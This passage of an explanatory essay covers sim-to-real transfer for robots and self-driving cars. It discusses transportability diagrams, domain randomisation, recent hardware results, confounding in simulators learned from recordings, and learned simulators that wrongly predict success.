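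Pearl and Bareinboim record these assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra marker on every variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings. In this example, the weather has a marker and the collision does not. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding from such a diagram whether an effect is transportable. If every variable has a marker, the experiments in the first setting are no help.

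We can't always tell from data alone where the markers belong. Suppose the records include whether the wipers were on but not whether the road was wet. In the simulator, the wipers run in 20 percent of emergencies, all on wet roads. In another city, they run in 40 percent. If it rains more there and 40 percent of emergencies happen on wet roads, braking will prevent a collision 81 percent of the time. If drivers there also use their wipers to clear dust and the roads are no wetter than in the simulator, the rate is still 88 percent. To choose the right figure, we have to know why the wipers run more often. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point using language skills as a stand-in for age.

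An agent cannot check its simulator against the real world, so engineers have to use physics, road tests or other real data to find out which mechanisms the two share.

### Varying the simulator on purpose

When engineers are unsure of a parameter, they can train the agent with many different values, a method called domain randomisation. The program might draw a new friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8 for each episode, so that a car at 20 metres per second needs 26 to 51 metres to stop. An agent that cannot tell how slippery the road is will learn to brake early if collisions are penalised heavily enough. An agent with memory can do better by braking lightly, observing how the car responds and adjusting its plan.

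This protects the agent against uncertainty about friction, as long as the real value is within or close to the range. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car would need about 204 metres to stop, and training would not have prepared the agent for that. Widening the range to include ice might make an agent without memory drive much too cautiously on dry roads.

Domain randomisation cannot teach an agent about a cause that the simulator leaves out. Engineers can vary the strength of a simulated robot's motors from one episode to the next, but if the simulator does not model the battery, working the motors hard never weakens them. The trained agent may still cope with a low battery, because it has practised with weak motors, but it will not have learned to avoid draining the battery.

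### Results on real robots

*DexSim2Real* (2026) compares three kinds of domain randomisation on a pick-and-place task. One of them adjusts the randomisation automatically. The new method uses a large pretrained model to help choose the parameters, partly by judging how realistic the simulation looks. The success rates were:

| Randomisation | In simulation | On hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 71.5% |
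| Automatic | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Guided by a pretrained model | 96.8% | 92.3% |

The methods were less than 4 percentage points apart in simulation but almost 21 points apart on hardware, where the new method averaged 78.2 percent over six tasks. Simulated scores therefore predicted real performance poorly. The new method also combined several types of sensor, which may account for part of its advantage.

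*FetchMan* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that walks to an object and picks it up. Its training combined imitation with reinforcement learning and used no data from the real robot. The final policy succeeded in 73.3 percent of attempts on hardware. Replacing the vision network in an earlier version reduced success in simulation from 67 to 42 percent, and with the replacement the robot never completed the whole task on hardware. The researchers think that the original network represents geometry more accurately, and that geometry differs less than appearance between simulated and real scenes.

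Engineers can also give the agent less to learn. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), an agent trained in simulation decided where a robot should touch an object, while a conventional controller planned the movements. Without further training, the real robot pushed most objects to their targets in every trial, and succeeded 88 percent of the time in a harder task that involved tipping objects against a step. An agent that learned the whole task succeeded 35 percent of the time.

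Simulated data can help even when the agent only imitates. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), humanoid robots trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded in 43.3 percent of real attempts, about the same as the 46.7 percent for robots trained on 100 real demonstrations. With 800 simulated demonstrations, the rate rose to 66.7 percent. The advantage was larger when the researchers moved the robot's starting point or the objects, with 69 percent success after simulated training and 23 percent after real training. The simulator could easily provide many more arrangements of the same objects, so it did not need better physics than the real demonstrations to produce these gains.

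Transfer is still unreliable for some tasks. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five imitation methods only on simulated data, then tested them on a real robot arm. The best method succeeded in 25 percent of attempts overall and in 1 of 10 attempts to hang a mug on a rack. The methods ranked in the same order as in simulation, so the simulator was still useful for comparing them.

Success on hardware is evidence that a policy works under the tested conditions, but the policy's predictions may still be inaccurate. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the real world, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a policy does in each. A car that brakes early and keeps correcting its speed can stop safely even if its agent learned the wrong friction coefficient.

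### Simulators learned from recordings

Amigo and colleagues' simulator was a neural network trained on recordings, and many researchers now build simulators this way. The recordings include the effects of batteries, soft materials and other things that are hard to describe in equations, whether or not anyone understands them. But a learned simulator also depends on who chose the recorded actions and why.

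For example, a driver waits at a junction until the side road is clear and then pulls out. The car's camera faces forwards, so the recordings don't show the side road, which is clear half the time. The car crosses safely every time it pulls out in the recordings, so a network trained on them will learn to predict a safe crossing whenever a car pulls out. An agent can then pull out at random moments a million times in the learned simulator without an accident. If it did the same on the real road, it would pull out into traffic half the time.

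The agent's own trials are not confounded, so it correctly learns what the program does. But the program produces outcomes with the probability

P(outcome | view, action)

from the recordings, while a driver who cannot see the side road needs

P(outcome | view, do(action))

More trials make the estimate of the first probability more precise, but they don't make it an estimate of the second. In the earlier example, programmers put confounded recovery rates into the clinic simulator by hand. A network trained on recordings picks up the same kind of error without anyone deciding to include it.

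A larger network would not solve the problem. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves this with two environments that produce identical recordings, although the same action always succeeds in one and succeeds half the time in the other. The junction recordings are ambiguous in the same way. They would look the same if cars on the side road always stopped for anyone who pulled out, in which case pulling out would be safe at any time.

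A second camera that showed the side road would remove the confounding. Real trials can also help, but only if engineers label which actions were the agent's own. Suppose they have 1,000 recordings of the driver pulling out safely and add 100 trials on a test track, with the same traffic, in which the agent pulls out at random moments and is blocked 50 times. A network trained on all the data without labels would predict a safe crossing about 95 percent of the time (1,050 out of 1,100), when the correct figure for the agent is 50 percent.

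### Recordings that leave out actions

Yu distinguishes confounding from a simpler problem, in which the recordings contain no examples of an action. If the demonstrator always takes an action worth half a point, the recordings don't show whether the alternative is worth 1 point or nothing. Any learner that relies only on the recordings risks an average loss of at least a quarter of a point in one of the two cases. A single real trial of the alternative would show which case holds.

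A learned simulator may still predict an outcome for an action absent from its training data. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that a network can learn to ignore the action if the recorded policy nearly always did the same thing in a given state, because the network can then predict the next image from the state alone. When an agent later tries a different action in that state, the simulator shows what would have followed the usual one.

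Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, developed a test for when to trust a learned simulator's recommendation, based on the simulator's estimated error and how well the recordings cover the actions being compared. In a simulated task where a robot pushes objects across a table, decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The visual quality of the predicted videos did not show which decisions were good. Running the simulator more times reduced random variation in its predictions but not their bias. The researchers had to carry out new actions where coverage was missing.

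Their test assumes no hidden confounders. The junction simulator would presumably pass it, because the recordings contain many examples of pulling out and the simulator perfectly predicts other recordings by the same driver.

### Invented successes

Learned simulators of robots often show success where the real robot would fail. *WoVR* (2026) describes a case where the simulator shows a robot grasping an object, but the real robot misses it when it makes the same movements. An agent that practises in such a simulator earns reward for a grasp that would fail on the real robot.

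*DreamTrue* (2026) measures this tendency by comparing learned simulators with a conventional physics simulator, which served as the ground truth. The trend for the earlier models implies that they would predict a success rate of about 18 percent for a policy that succeeded 10 percent of the time in the physics simulator. Further training with counterfactual examples reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost eliminated the overall bias towards success. Since the comparison was with another simulator, these figures don't show how accurate the predictions would be for real robots.

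Confounding could produce this kind of optimism. A skilled operator closes the gripper only when the object is in the right place, perhaps judging this from an angle the robot's camera doesn't have, so in the recordings closing the gripper nearly always leads to a successful grasp. But a network could also wrongly predict success because its training data contained too few failures, so we can't tell from the optimism alone which explanation is correct.

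Collecting data from a robot's own play may reduce both problems. A program chooses the actions, so engineers can record everything that influenced them. The data also include many failures, because the robot is unskilled. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a simulator on this kind of data and used it to predict the success rates of various other policies. Each policy ran 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the simulator. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88, higher than for the other learned simulators tested.
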